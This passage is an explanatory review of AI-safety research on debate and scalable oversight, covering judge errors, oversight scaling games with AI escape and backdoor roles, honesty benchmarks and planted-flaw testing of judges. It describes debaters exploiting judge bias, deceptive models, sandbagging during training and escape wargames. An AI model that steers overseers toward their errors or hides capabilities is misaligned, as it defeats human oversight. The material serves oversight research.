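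Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that stops it from gaining by giving wrong answers, without using much more computation than the prover. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to train that estimator, and the result also depends on how well matched the two models are. In a reply to a reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says the estimator has to have the prover's knowledge, and a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against.

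An honest prover is guaranteed to win only under two further assumptions. It must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion.

Suppose a conclusion follows the majority of nine studies, six of which support it. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 15%, even if errors tend to occur together. If the conclusion instead needed all nine studies to be right, the risk could be as high as 45%. For a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps to be right, a 0.1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 100% chance that the proof fails.

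Mathematical proofs are therefore a poor fit for this protocol. Barnes similarly objects, in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, that the method excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for the rest. When an argument is unstable, the protocol still does not reward false claims, but an honest prover may also lose.

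Stability also affects how much training is needed. With nine subclaims per round and four rounds, a debate that picked subclaims at random would reach a single hidden flaw about once in 6,561 tries (9⁴). If every round were as stable as the example with nine studies, developers would need only about 81 debates (3⁴) to get a useful training signal. But if each round splits a proof into two halves that must both be correct, ten rounds take about 1,024 debates (2¹⁰) with or without stability.

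The protocol's main theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun, now co-authors, found and corrected the error. The latest revision dates from July 2026.

### When the judge is wrong

Much of this theory takes the judge's answers as given. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, models human judgement as a function that returns one fixed answer to each question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) lets the answers vary at random, a problem that repetition can reduce. As with panels, though, repetition does not remove errors that all the judges share.

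Shared errors are worse in a debate because the debaters influence which question reaches the judge. One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving imagined a judge who rates every negatively worded claim as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could exploit this bias. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a partial remedy. The debater who attacks the claim may overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions, say 1%, and the other debater wins only if its argument survives. An argument that depends on one doubtful answer would fail, but one with several separate lines of support could succeed.

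A judge's error rate on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how the judge will do once models have trained to win debates. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but if the models learned to steer half of their debates onto those questions, the judge would be wrong about half the time.

### Simulations with model judges

The success of oversight probably also depends on how far the system's ability exceeds the judge's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They rated the models in each role with the Elo system from chess, in which

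chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the two players' ratings. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

They then examined how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena. From the fitted lines, they predicted how often oversight would succeed when the system is 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

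| Game | The Guard's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The predictions also assume the best number of intermediate stages, in which each model that passes helps to oversee a slightly stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed about 73% of the time.

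More capable judges did better in most of the debate experiments, while more capable debaters were not noticeably harder to judge. This is good news for AI judges, because developers can upgrade them much faster than human judges will improve. No people played the Guard, and the Houdinis deceived because they were instructed to, so the numbers do not predict how people would do against a system with its own reasons to deceive.

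Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure something different, which is how much a protocol rewards honesty. Their agent score difference is

log(p₁) − log(p₂),

where p₁ is the probability the judge gives the correct answer after a model has argued for it, and p₂ is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after a model has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29.

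A protocol's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it rewards a model for being truthful. A judge who believes everything a mostly truthful model says will be right most of the time, but gives the model no reason to stay truthful, because the judge would believe a lie just as readily. By contrast, the judge in the 1,000-step example, with one challenge per argument, accepts 90% of sound arguments and 27% of flawed ones, so a model rewarded for approval does best when its arguments are sound.

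As a demonstration, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and some of the models arguing before it had a calculator that it lacked. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Letting the judge question a single adviser gave honesty less of an advantage than having the judge answer alone. The questions were easy and had known answers, and the models lied because they were told to. The results are evidence of how the protocols compare when the judge is one weak AI model, and people may not be misled in the same ways.

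### Testing judges with planted flaws

Developers can test their judges by planting flaws in some of the sound arguments the judges review. The judges should not know which arguments contain flaws or how many do. Ideally, they would not know about the test at all, since they might search harder than usual if they did.

Showing with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 5% of flaws takes 59 planted flaws if the judge catches them all, 93 if the judge misses one, and 124 if the judge misses two. Even a good judge, with a true miss rate of 2%, has only a 30% chance of catching all 59.

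If one argument in ten contains a flaw, as might be realistic, a judge would have to review about 590 arguments to encounter 59 flaws, which would take about 295 hours at half an hour per argument. Several judges could divide the work, but the result would then measure the group's performance, and a careless judge might go unnoticed. Developers should also vary the difficulty of the flaws to see where judges begin to fail. To support a claim about the hardest level, they would need to test judges on 59 flaws at that level.

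A test of human judges should match the task they will perform. For a debate, it should present a disputed step with a model defending it, and include challenges to sound steps so that it also measures false rejections. Results also depend on who the judges are. Barnes and Christiano got poor verdicts from online workers, partly because the workers were inattentive. They then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question incorrectly, which gave them careful judges who still knew less than the debaters.

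Experts may be able to supply the ground truth when nobody can plant a flaw in a sound argument. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues) proposes testing people on tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists and current models cannot. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) also suggests using finished research projects whose results are too recent to be in the model's training data.

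Planted flaws can be harder than typical ones if the people planting them choose subtle errors. But there are several reasons to expect them to be easier than the errors that matter most:

- A person has to think of a flaw in order to plant it, and models may make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested.
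- A planted flaw is usually in one known place. The flaw in an obfuscated argument could be in any of a thousand.
- Training on human approval removes the errors that judges notice and leaves the others, and debaters may steer towards questions that judges get wrong.

The miss rate on planted flaws is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. To get closer to the real rate, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team instruct an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help.

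### Can oversight tolerate human error?

The case for tolerating some error from judges starts from the fact that training only needs them to favour good arguments on average. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which this might be enough. An AI agent does research inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for, say, 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. Debate training continues throughout to keep the error rate from drifting upwards.

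If no single mistake can do much damage, a small error rate is acceptable. Suppose the agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 5% wrong, and each mistake wastes a day. The company loses 50 days, but the 950 correct answers may be worth it. Buhl and colleagues assume that judges reward correct answers reliably enough, that the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments, and that the model does not hide its best strategies during training. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

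Bowkis and colleagues argue the opposite about research on whether AI systems are safe. This research ends in an overall judgement about the next system, and if that judgement is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. Scientists usually correct their errors through later experiments, but here the error could first come to light through a catastrophe. A 5% error rate would then mean a 5% risk of disaster rather than 50 wasted days.

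Debate and task-splitting may not help enough with that judgement. Experts will still disagree on some parts of it, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. The judgement also requires combining the evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 5%. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols have no satisfactory way of handling such connections, even when every paper is correct about its own result.

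Buhl, Pfau and Irving co-wrote both papers, and the two positions are compatible. Human error is tolerable when each mistake does little harm and someone can correct it later, and much less so when a single verdict leads to something irreversible. The two situations are hard to separate. The agent in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues does AI research that can include alignment work, so its small mistakes could end up in the evidence used to decide whether the next system is safe. Someone also has to judge whether the setting is low-stakes, and a mistake in that judgement could do serious harm.
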